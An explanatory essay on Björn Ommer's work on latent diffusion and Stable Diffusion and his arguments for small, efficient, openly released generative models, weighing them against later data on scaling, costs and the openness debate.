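# Björn Ommer's case for small, efficient, openly available generative AI models

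## Stable Diffusion and how it was made to run on home computers

Björn Ommer is a German computer scientist who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. He holds a chair at LMU Munich and heads the university's Computer Vision & Learning Group (CompVis). The group developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, a model released in August 2022 that turns written descriptions into pictures. LMU made Ommer its Chief AI Officer from 1 October 2025 (LMU, 2025). He also co-chairs the Bavarian AI Council, which advises the state government. He joined the council in January 2024 (Munich Center for Machine Learning, *New Appointment to the Bavarian AI Council*, 2024).

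Since the release, Ommer has drawn on Stable Diffusion in a wider argument about generative AI, meaning models that learn patterns from data and produce new text, images or other content. He argues that researchers can build powerful models that run cheaply on hardware people already own, and that making models ever larger is not the only way forward. The second view gave a 2023 LMU interview with him its title, *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms*. He also argues that open release spreads research beyond a handful of companies and makes everyone else less dependent on them, and that the risk of misuse does not justify keeping models closed.

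A reader can accept that models should need less computing power without accepting that anyone should publish them. But the technical result came first, and Ommer's group presented it from early on as a remedy for the concentration of AI in a few companies. Deutscher Zukunftspreis' *Democratization of Generative AI* (2024), the group's entry for a German innovation prize, describes a field in which only the largest, mostly American, companies could still develop and operate the models. The stated goal was an equally powerful model that needed far less computing power.

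### Weights, training and openness

A model of this kind is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs many examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Training happens once and takes a great deal of computation. After that, the weights no longer change. Running the finished model takes less computation than training it, but that computation is repeated for every request.

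Ommer's point about home computers applies to running Stable Diffusion, not training it. Training used 256 data-centre graphics cards, on servers that the start-up Stability AI provided, and no household could have repeated it. Fine-tuning takes much less computing power. It means training the finished weights a little further on a small set of data, such as one illustrator's drawings, to adapt the model to a particular use.

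A model has open weights if its developer lets anyone download them, whether or not the training data and code are also public. Whoever has the weights can run the model without anyone's permission or knowledge. Open source is a stricter term, which requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, change and share the system. Ommer and the press often call Stable Diffusion open source. Its code and weights are public, but its licence prohibits certain uses, so "open weights" is more exact. The Freedom of Development Project acknowledges in a notice on its later *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, which has matching prohibitions, that they make it "not a free software license".

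### Latent diffusion, step by step

Diffusion models existed before Ommer's group began working with them. To train one, researchers gradually add random noise to a photograph until only noise remains, and teach a network to reverse the process. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture.

The drawback was the amount of computation, because the network had to process every pixel at every step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which Ommer's group set out its method, put the training of the strongest earlier models at the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics card. Producing 50,000 pictures took about five days on its faster successor, the A100. Home graphics cards also often had too little memory to generate high-resolution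 images this way at all, according to *State of the Art on Diffusion Models for Visual Computing* (2023).

Most of this effort went into detail that viewers don't notice. Ommer explains this with the example of a meadow in LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023). A viewer expects the grass to be in the right place and have the right colour and length, but does not care which way each blade points. So the group compressed images to what matters, ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, and left the blades of grass to be "simply hallucinated into the picture" afterwards.

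The images are compressed by an autoencoder, a pair of networks that the researchers train first. The encoder turns an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent representation that gives the method its name, and the decoder turns the grid back into pixels. The pair is trained to reproduce closely the features that matter to human perception. Another network learns to tell real image patches from reconstructed ones, which penalises blur. After training, the autoencoder's weights stay fixed, and many different diffusion models can use it.

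Noise then goes onto the small grid, and the pixels play no further part. If $z_0$ is the grid for a training image, its noisy version at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ fix the proportions of image and noise. As $t$ rises from 1 to 1,000, the image fades and the noise takes over. Because the formula leads straight to any step, training never has to go through the whole sequence.

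A second network, a U-Net (a design that shrinks its input through successive layers and then enlarges it again), receives the noisy grid and estimates the noise in it. It also receives the text. A text encoder converts the caption into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word, and these enter the U-Net through a mechanism called cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

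Each position in the picture has a query, a row of $Q$. Each piece of text has a key, a row of $K$, and a value, a row of $V$. Multiplying each query by each key gives a score for how relevant that piece of text is to that position. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each query and key, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax function converts them into weights that add up to one for each position. Each position then receives an average of the values, using those weights. With the caption "a red barn in snow", the region where the barn is forming can draw mostly on "red" and "barn", and the ground around it on "snow".

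The whole of the diffusion training serves to make one quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))$$

Here $x$ is a training image, which the encoder has compressed to the grid $z_0$, and $y$ is its caption. The noise $\epsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $t$ is a step picked at random. The U-Net is $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Its output $\hat{\epsilon}$ is an estimate of the noise, given the noisy grid $z_t$, the step number and the encoded caption $\tau_\theta(y)$. The squared double bars add up the squared differences between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over images, captions, noise and steps. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this average. In the 2021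 paper, the text encoder was trained together with the U-Net. For Stable Diffusion, the developers used an existing text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, and kept its weights fixed.

To generate a picture, the computer first fills a grid with random numbers. It then uses the U-Net to estimate the noise in the grid, removes a portion of that noise, and repeats these two steps about 50 times. Finally, the decoder runs once to turn the result into pixels and add the fine texture.

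In Stable Diffusion's usual format, a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. The autoencoder shortens each side by a factor of eight and keeps four values at each position, which leaves 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Over 50 steps, a model working on pixels would process about 39.3 million values. The latent model processes about 820,000, and decoding the result once adds another 786,432, so the total is about 24 times lower.

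Actual speed improves by less than that. Rombach and colleagues timed both approaches on inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of an image, using equally large networks and an autoencoder that left 16 times fewer values. Output rose from 0.26 to 0.97 images a second at 256 by 256 pixels, and from 0.07 to 0.34 at 512 by 512. That is a speedup of between three and a half and five times, with the greater gain at the larger size. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in values partly because a U-Net shrinks the image internally anyway, so a pixel model already does much of its work at low resolution.

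### How much compression is best

The autoencoder must compress images enough to save computation without destroying the picture before it reaches the diffusion model. To find that range, Rombach and colleagues trained six models that differed in how far the autoencoder shortened each side of the image. Each model had about 390 million weights and was trained on one A100 GPU for two million steps, using 256 by 256 pixel images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. The reconstruction column in the table below gives the FID for the autoencoder alone. The totals for images processed are the batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

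| Each side shortened by | Grid | Images per training step | Images processed in all | Reconstruction FID | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pixels) | 256 × 256 | 7 | 14 million | none | slow progress |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 9 | 18 million | 0.16 | slow progress |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 40 | 80 million | 0.58 | good balance |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 64 | 128 million | 1.14 | good balance |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 112 | 224 million | 5.15 | good balance |
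| 32 | 8 × 8 | 112 | 224 million | 31.83 | quality stalls early |

After two million training steps, the model with a factor of eight had an FID 38 points better than the pixel model, a very wide gap. But it processed 64 images at a time and the pixel model only seven, so it had trained on about nine times as many images by the end of the comparison. The 38 points therefore measure how far each model gets on one graphics card. This is the right comparison for Ommer's purposes, because he is concerned with scarce hardware, but it doesn't show that compression itself improves pictures or which approach would win if hardware were unlimited.

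The results were strong but somewhat mixed compared with the best models of the time. On ImageNet, the group's best model reached an FID of 3.60 (lower is better) after the equivalent of 271 days of training on one V100 GPU. ADM, a pixel-based diffusion model from OpenAI, scored 4.59 after 962 days, and a variant with an extra enlarging stage scored 3.85. ADM did better on photographs of bedrooms, scoring 1.90 against 2.95, but needed roughly four times as much training compute. In generating images from text, a latent model with 1.45 billion weights scored 12.63, close to the 12.24 of OpenAI's GLIDE, which had 6 billion weights.

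The method was still slower than generative adversarial networks, an older technique, because it generated an image in many steps rather than a single pass. According to the paper, the autoencoder could also become a bottleneck in tasks that require pixel-level accuracy.

Image models have long since surpassed all these scores. Stability AI replaced the U-Net with a different kind of network in the third generation of Stable Diffusion, but the move into a compressed space has lasted longer. *Generative Models*, a 2026 survey, still presents it as a way to cut computation and memory drastically while keeping the essential visual information.

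### The release of August 2022

Stable Diffusion used this method with much more data and computing power. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which opened the model to researchers first, named two leaders of the work: Robin Rombach of the LMU group and Patrick Esser, a co-author of the 2021 paper who by then worked at Runway, a company that makes AI tools for video. LAION, a German non-profit that assembled the collection of captioned images, and the research collective EleutherAI supported the work. LMU's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022) correctly credits the algorithm to Ommer's group, but the finished model was a joint product. Ommer's role was as head of the laboratory where the method was developed.

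The public release followed on 22 August 2022, and anyone could now download the weights. As the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote a week later, "they released the whole thing", whereas OpenAI offered its rival DALL-E 2 only as an online service.

Stable Diffusion was released under CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), one of a family of licences that permit free use and redistribution, including commercial use, but restrict what people may do with the model. Willison's list of prohibited uses includes breaking the law, generating false information, discriminating against individuals and giving medical advice. Anyone who fine-tunes the model and passes on the result must impose the same restrictions, as SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* explains. However, nothing in the weights enforces these legal terms. The software did include a filter for unwanted images, switched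 on by default, but Stability AI told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could readily adjust its settings.

The launch announcement promised images of 512 by 512 pixels in a few seconds on a home graphics card with under 10 gigabytes of memory. By the public release, the model needed 6.9 gigabytes. This is plausible given its size. According to CompVis, the U-Net has 860 million weights and the text encoder 123 million. At the usual four bytes each, these take up about 3.9 gigabytes, and the remaining memory holds the decoder and intermediate results. For cards with less than 10 gigabytes, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* recommended storing each number in two bytes, which halves the space for the weights. These requirements were within reach of a good gaming computer in 2022 but not an ordinary office laptop. Stability AI at first recommended Nvidia cards and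 promised versions for Apple's and AMD's chips later. In LMU's *AI* (2025), an interview, Ommer recalled that the goal had been to go further and run the trained models locally on smartphones.

### What the few gigabytes contain

Stable Diffusion is often wrongly described as a compressed copy of its training images, and its makers helped to spread this description. Stability AI announced a single file that "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". In its 2023 portrait of Ommer, the university described billions of training images as fitting into a few gigabytes on people's home computers. Taken literally, these descriptions would make the model an archive from which users retrieve pictures.

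The model file is too small to store all the training images. Training drew on about two billion images with English captions, so 3.9 gigabytes come to roughly two bytes per image, less than a single pixel needs. Even compressed into the autoencoder's 64 × 64 × 4 format, two billion images would fill some 33 terabytes at one byte per value, more than 8,000 times the size of the model. The file holds only weights, which are numbers that training adjusted until the network could predict noise well across all those images. The weights therefore reflect what the images have in common. The university's first announcement, in 2022, had used the more careful wording of distilling the "essence" of the images.

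Although the network averages only two bytes per image, it can learn individual pictures that appear many times on the web, and hence in the training data. CompVis acknowledged in the model card that nobody had removed duplicates from the data and that its developers had seen some memorisation of repeated images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) then used captions from the training data and one prompt of their own to get Stable Diffusion to produce images that combined memorised foregrounds and backgrounds. Some of the objects matched their source in content but not pixel by pixel, so a search for exact copies would have missed them.

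## Size: Ommer's claim that bigger models are not the way forward

Stable Diffusion took little computing power to run because Ommer's group had found computation that an image model could do without. Ommer has since drawn a wider conclusion, that developers should stop counting on ever larger models. He argues that scaling, the use of more computing power, more data and more weights, has stopped making models better, that it costs too much for all but a few companies, and that many uses do not need a large model. The last two claims could be true even if the first is false. Larger models may keep improving while most organisations cannot afford to train one, and a person who only wants to dictate an email may not need the improvement.

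### Ommer's statements from 2023 to 2026

Ommer made his strongest statement against scaling in November 2023, when he told LMU that models were "no longer getting more intelligent simply by being scaled up" with more computing power and training data. He also argued that computing power was becoming the deciding factor in the AI race, and pointed to the US ban on exporting Nvidia's best chips to China. For companies with plenty of their own data, he recommended smaller models built for their specific needs.

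He still considered large models "indispensable" at first, because a model needs a great deal of training data to handle the full range of images or language. Developers could then adapt them to particular uses and shrink them. If the first model was openly available, the expensive initial training would have to happen only once. A month later the Süddeutsche Zeitung ran an article on his position, which MCML's *How a Munich AI Professor Fights Against the Megalomania of the Industry* (2023) sums up as making models "smaller but smarter", partly to save resources.

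By January 2025, Ommer's emphasis had moved to cost. In *Worum es in der KI jetzt geht*, an essay for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Ommer (2025) argued that models were rapidly becoming more expensive to develop because they had grown faster than hardware had improved. They needed many millions of hours of training on almost endless data, as well as extensive human feedback. Ommer took this as a sign that their intelligence was still limited, and called the approach neither sustainable nor scalable in the long run.

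Yet the same passage credits transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with scaling well to large amounts of training data. It also calls the ability to scale such technology an essential skill, as decisive for Germany's economic future as knowledge of combustion engines was in the past. These statements conflict with the view that scaling is finished, so the essay makes more sense as an argument for cheaper scaling.

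In November 2025, LMU asked Ommer about the warning from two years earlier. "We're seeing precisely these dynamics unfold," he replied. He said development had become so expensive that even large companies could not keep adding data and making models bigger. Progress required really new data, and content owners were suing over data already used. He added that "real intelligence" does not come from scaling alone, and that future systems should learn from fewer, more carefully chosen examples with less repetition.

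In the same interview he compared large foundation models, general models trained on broad data, to an operating system. Most people would use compact applications derived from them. Dictating an email on a phone, for example, does not require a model with many billions of weights. This is his clearest argument that small models are enough for many purposes, but it depends on someone still training the large ones.

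When Lüber (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is like electricity*, asked whether Germany could meet the demand for computing capacity, Ommer granted that large language models benefit from ever more data. He said Germany might not be in the best position to compete for power and chips, but he did not think it had to. He saw its strength in industrial applications, where millions of pictures from social networks are of little help and companies have the specific data and expertise they need. Here Ommer is arguing about where Germany should focus its efforts, and he does not repeat his earlier claim that scaling no longer works.

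### How far the largest models have come

The 2023 statement was a fair description of that year, since the leading models had hardly improved for months at the time of the interview. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126.2 on it, and the best model of February 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scores 126.5.

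Ommer's claim failed as a forecast. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. The gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of mid-2024, was only about four points. Much of the later rise came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, which takes more computing power per request. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability.

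In August 2026, 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Six per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

Ommer still has some grounds for the word "simply" in his sentence. GPT-4.5, the best model without reasoning in Epoch AI's series, scored 137.6 in February 2025. A few weeks earlier, o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, had scored 141.5. In this case, adding reasoning did more than further scaling. Epoch AI also estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth of the previous year's training compute to reach the same capability, so better methods have mattered a great deal.

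But the leading companies used both better methods and more computing power, and even the models without reasoning kept improving. Anyone who concluded from the 2023 interview that larger budgets would stop producing better models would have been badly wrong.

The later remark about "real intelligence" is harder to judge because Ommer gives no test for it. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The best models still have gaps, but this result doesn't settle whether further scaling will close them.

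### What scaling costs

The argument about cost has held up much better, with one exception. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These sums cover more than training, but no university and hardly any European company could afford even a small part of them.

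The exception is Ommer's statement in November 2025 that even large companies could not carry on in this way. A year later they were spending far more. His long-run claim is safer, since growth this fast must eventually end. Anthropic's third quarter corresponds to almost $40 billion a year, and two more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $640 billion. Neither this arithmetic nor Ommer's essay shows when the growth will end, so the claim is of little use to anyone planning for the next few years.

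A small budget can buy a useful model. *Souveräne Sprachmodelle aus Deutschland* (Plogsties, 2026) gives figures for ELMOD, a language model with 2.7 billion weights from Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute. ELMOD was trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, using 64 H100 cards, Nvidia's data-centre processors. Training took about 52,000 card-hours, or 34 days if all the cards ran without a break. At about €2 per card-hour, it cost some €104,000, roughly what Anthropic spends on compute every two minutes. That sum excludes experiments and preliminary studies.

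ELMOD's developers report in Fraunhofer IIS's *LLMs in Transition* (2026) that it runs on a smartphone, which fits Ommer's example of dictation well. The institute is also helping to develop SOOFI, a family of language models with up to 100 billion weights, so its researchers evidently do not expect phone-sized models to cover every need.

### Ommer's group on cheaper training

Latent diffusion reduced the computation needed to generate images, but training still required a lot of it. *TREAD* (Krause, Phan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Ommer's group, reports that training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours on A100 cards. The same training would take more than four years on four of these cards, the number used in the group's experiments. The paper describes a way to train with less computation.

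It applies to diffusion transformers, which have largely replaced the U-Net. A diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 256 by 256 pixel image is compressed to a grid of 32 by 32 positions, which gives 256 tokens when each patch covers two by two positions. Normally every token passes through every layer. The attention mechanism compares each token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens.

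With TREAD, a random half of the tokens skips most of the middle layers at each training step and rejoins the others near the end of the network. In the skipped layers, attention takes about a quarter of the usual computation and everything else about half. Older methods saved computation by masking, which discards some tokens and makes the network fill in what is missing. TREAD keeps the information from the skipped tokens available to the last layers. After training, every token passes through every layer.

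The benefit depends on the share of tokens that take the shortcut. In a small model with 130 million weights, the FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, was 43.5 without routing. It fell to 26.5 when a quarter of the tokens took the shortcut and to 21.3 when half did, but rose to 49.3 when three quarters did. Krause and colleagues think the shortcut improves learning because early layers have to produce features that much later layers can use directly.

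For a larger model with 675 million weights, training sped up from 1.86 to 3.03 steps per second. The model also needed far fewer steps, and together the two effects let it match the standard version's best result 37 times faster.

That figure applies to images generated without guidance, a technique most users rely on to strengthen the prompt's influence. With guidance, the standard model reached an FID of 2.27 after 1,400 passes through the training images. The TREAD model reached 2.09 after 740, and the last 60 of those had to run without the shortcut for guidance to work properly. Allowing for TREAD's faster steps, the saving is about a factor of three, which is far less than 37 but still a large gain for a university laboratory.

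A year later, Krause, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Token-Sparse Diffusion Models*, dealt with the problem of guidance. The usual method runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two results. This roughly doubles the cost, and models trained with shortcuts respond poorly to it. The group's alternative, Sparse Guidance, gives the prompt to both runs but lets more tokens skip layers in one of them, which makes that run weaker. It then combines the two predictions:

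$$D_{\text{SG}} = D_{\text{weak}} + \omega\,(D_{\text{strong}} - D_{\text{weak}})$$

Here $D_{\text{strong}}$ and $D_{\text{weak}}$ are the predictions of the two runs. When $\omega$ is greater than 1, the result moves past the strong prediction, away from the mistakes of the weak one. Tokens skip layers in this process, which also saves computation. For a model trained with routing, FID improved from 2.95 with the usual guidance to 2.07, without the extra training that TREAD had needed. When set for speed instead of quality, the method matched the baseline with up to 58 per cent fewer operations.

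The group then trained a text-to-image model with 2.5 billion weights on 100 million images, about a twentieth of the number used to train Stable Diffusion. With Sparse Guidance, it scored higher than several larger models on a measure that predicts which pictures people will prefer. This is good evidence for "smaller but smarter". But the second stage of training also used pictures made by other image generators, so the model relied partly on earlier ones. It is also nearly three times the size of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion. The gains from TREAD persisted as the test models grew, and a company with a hundred times the hardware can use the published method to train a larger model. Research of this kind makes it cheaper for small laboratories to enter the field but gives them no lasting advantage over big ones.

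### What runs on one graphics card

Small models have improved quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run language models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent on a test of difficult science questions in July 2025, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI warned that developers more often tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

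Later scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index allow a rough update. The table pairs each of four models small enough for such a card with the leading model that had a similar score. At half a byte per weight, a common compression for home use, the largest of the four needs 17.5 of the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes.

| Small model | Released | Score | Leading model with a similar score | Released | Score | Months behind |
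|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 12 |

The delay may have grown to a year or more, but this estimate rests on only four models, and the scores are uncertain by several points. Discussions of open models often cite a shorter delay, which covers models of any size, including some far too large for a home computer. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

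Part of the progress in small models also comes from large ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller versions of its large reasoning model R1, made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The version with about 33 billion weights fits on a gaming card and scored 62 per cent on the science questions, twice GPT-4's score in 2023. Ommer described nearly the same sequence in his first interview, with the large model coming first and the compact one after it. If nobody paid for the largest models, the small ones would therefore probably improve more slowly.

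According to LMU, Stable Diffusion could run on smartphones as well as PCs by November 2023, as Ommer's group had intended. The group's newer model has 2.5 billion weights, which would need about 5 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. The text encoder would need more, but a gaming computer could still run the model.

For dictation, picture editing or sorting a company's documents, a delay of a year hardly matters, and Ommer is right that a compact model is often good enough. The delay matters much more to a mathematician who needs the strongest model available.

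Low cost alone, however, is a weak reason for a company to run a model on its own hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price customers pay to reach a given benchmark score using models on somebody else's servers falls by a factor of five to ten each year, although much of the progress in the highest scores came from more expensive models. A company that only wants last year's capability at low cost can therefore rent it instead of buying graphics cards. It needs some other reason to prefer its own model, such as keeping its data in-house or not depending on the supplier.

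## Openness: research access and independence from a few large firms

A company that rents a model has to send its data to the supplier, who also decides what the model costs and how long it stays available. Ommer's case for open release starts from this dependence. Some of its premises are much stronger than others.

### Research outside the big companies

When LMU published its portrait of Ommer in July 2023, Google and Meta had not opened their image and video generators to the public, and OpenAI kept the workings of DALL-E 2 secret. The companies cited the risk of pornography and fake news. Ommer replied that this logic would leave future research to "only a small handful of tech companies". The companies' models needed server farms to run as well as to train, so a university could have done little with one even if it had the weights. Ommer's group therefore wanted a model that was both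 small and open.

When an LMU interviewer described the big companies as gatekeepers in November 2023, Ommer agreed and added that they also controlled the processors. Their customers therefore depend on them both to handle their data and to supply the computing power for every request. In MCML's research film *Björn Ommer* (2026), he still wanted AI to empower everyone, "not just those with the most computing power".

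Researchers have far more choice of language models now than in 2023. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 that used language models in their research rather than only mentioning them. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, the share using OpenAI's GPT fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, while the share using open-weight families reached 44.0 per cent. Of the papers that used several families, 87.2 per cent included at least one with open weights.

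Open weights also let a researcher archive a model and run it again years later, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a model on its own servers. Reproducing a result exactly may still require the same software, hardware and settings, according to *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*.

### Who pays for the first training

Ommer argues that others can avoid the high cost of initial training by fine-tuning an open model. Stability AI made the same case to the US government in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It estimated that training a language model with 70 billion weights from scratch would cost nearly $5 million. Outside developers, 1,417 of them, had already published 2,036 variants of SDXL, one of its open image models. Fine-tuning does save money, though Stability AI had a commercial interest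 in making the argument.

Even when a model is openly available, somebody must pay to train it, and to train another when it goes out of date. Stable Diffusion took 150,000 card-hours to train, worth some $600,000 at market prices, according to figures from Stability AI's founder Emad Mostaque in The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. This works out at $4 per card-hour, and about 24 days of continuous training on 256 cards. Stability AI, a London start-up, provided servers that belonged to Amazon's cloud service in the eastern United States, according to CompVis, so the German answer to American dominance still relied on American infrastructure.

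The Decoder found the $600,000 training cost encouraging because many companies could afford it, and suspected that staff and data cost more. That sum was enough to train a leading image model in 2022, but the third generation of Stable Diffusion cost around $10 million.

The companies that fund new models also set their licence terms. Stability AI took over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion in late 2022 and released version 2 and SDXL under licences much like the original one. In July 2024 it introduced a licence for its later models that requires businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to get a paid agreement. A month later, Robin Rombach and other former members of Ommer's group launched FLUX.1 through their own German company, Black Forest Labs. The company released the fastest version for any use and a stronger one for non-commercial use, but kept the best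 version on servers it controlled. Anyone can still run the 2022 weights, but free commercial use of the newest models has become less certain.

### A hospital with patient records

Ommer's example for data protection is medicine, where a model has to work with the records of particular patients. A hospital that used a closed model to help read scans would have to send every scan to the supplier's servers. To adapt the model to its equipment and patients, it would also have to upload past scans with their diagnoses. Ommer warned in 2023 that operators often reserve the right, in the small print, to train on whatever their customers enter. A contract can rule that out, but the records still leave the hospital.

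With open weights, a hospital can download the model and fine-tune it on a computer in its own building. Staff then run the fine-tuned model on each new scan. No record needs to leave the premises, and no supplier can change the model or raise its price while the hospital is using it.

This is the strongest part of the case for openness, but it holds only if the hospital runs the model itself. A hospital that rents an open model on an American company's servers still hands over its data. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* adds that local use requires sufficient computing power, so the argument depends on models being small as well as open. Stable Diffusion memorised some of its training images, and a model fine-tuned on the records of a few thousand patients could memorise details of them too. A careful hospital would therefore not share its fine-tuned model.

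### What other researchers can add

That caution makes Ommer's next premise harder to satisfy. He told LMU that quality "benefits hugely" when as many clever people as possible build on open code. In ordinary software, a programmer who finds a mistake can send in a correction, and everybody gets it with the next version. A fine-tuned model is a separate copy, and developers have no equally reliable way to merge thousands of copies into a better original. A large number of variants therefore shows that people find a model useful, but not necessarily that the original is improving.

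Outside researchers contribute more through published methods, such as the training shortcuts from Ommer's group. To develop such methods, they need to know how others trained their models, but most open releases don't include this information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 notable open releases includes the full account of training data that the strict definition of open source requires. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, released the weights, data and training code.

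### Gas, cars and the common good

Ommer also warns against national dependence. In 2023 he reminded LMU's readers that Germany had recently learned what it means to depend on a single external energy supplier, and asked where it would end up if private companies overseas met its growing need for computing. The comparison with Russian gas fits rented models well, since the supplier can end access, but it fits open weights poorly. A downloaded model isn't used up as gas is, so its developer can only refuse to provide the next one.

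In his newspaper essay of January 2025, Ommer compared AI to the car. Ford's Model T had democratised the car and made possible a century of further development, from which Germany in particular profited. It did so because its engineers learned to build their own cars, and cheap American ones would not have been enough. The essay argues that European companies and researchers likewise need access to the development process and the developers' expertise, as well as to finished models, to gain real sovereignty.

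A few months later Ommer gave the opening keynote at re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society. re:publica's announcement, *#rp25 speaker Björn Ommer*, said the talk would cover how to think of generative AI as a common good, affordable and available to everyone. Scholars of shared resources mean more by a commons than free availability. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also requires collective control over the data, computing power, documentation and energy behind a model, a standard Stable Diffusion would not meet.

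### What open release leaves in the same hands

The best-known version of this criticism is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*, which David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published in Nature in 2024. They grant that openness can let people inspect, reuse and build on a model. But making a competitive model takes huge amounts of data and computing power, workers to label data and rate answers, and software frameworks that large companies dominate, and publishing weights transfers none of these. It can even strengthen the company that releases them, since outsiders improve and popularise its technology without pay.

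Stable Diffusion fits about half of this description. The computing power stayed with Amazon and Stability AI, and a user who disliked the model could not train a replacement. But LAION had made its collection of training images public, and no large company controlled it.

Later work has largely supported the critique. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), closed models account for 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that the owners of PyTorch, a software framework created by Meta, can shape the designs and tests that other developers treat as standard.

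There is also evidence on the other side. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) weighs the charge of "open washing" against the possibility that firms catch up by learning from open technology. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that since 2023 the number of organisations releasing open-weight models has grown faster than the number releasing closed ones. Downloading a model still makes a big difference to the hospital in Ommer's example, which never wanted to train the next model, though Widder, Whittaker and West are right that a download doesn't enable anyone to do so.

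### Bavaria's own foundation model

When an interviewer objected in 2023 that users of open models were still not completely independent, Ommer agreed, calling this "the crux of the matter", and asked for a central computing infrastructure in Germany. Bavaria has since built part of one. Its BayernKI programme, which has up to €55 million in funding, gives researchers at the state's universities free use of 320 Nvidia H100 cards, according to LRZ, the supercomputing centre near Munich that runs it with the university in Erlangen. *BayernKI* (Wellein, Hammer and colleagues, 2026), a presentation of the programme, lists a basic allowance of 5,000 card-hours per project and a goal of granting access within three days. The allowance is plenty for fine-tuning, but training Stable Diffusion took 30 times as many card-hours.

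Ommer and the roboticist Wolfram Burgard coordinate a more ambitious project, a Bavarian foundation model. Ommer's 2025 essay describes a model that combines seeing, reading, touching and acting, which companies could adapt for uses from medical diagnosis to industrial robots. The project involves 48 researchers at eleven universities and includes 28 posts for early-career scientists, according to AIBE, a department of the university in Erlangen. One team will train the model on videos of keyhole and endoscopic operations to recognise whether a surgeon is preparing, cutting or stitching, and later to predict the next step, according to Regensburger Nachrichten.

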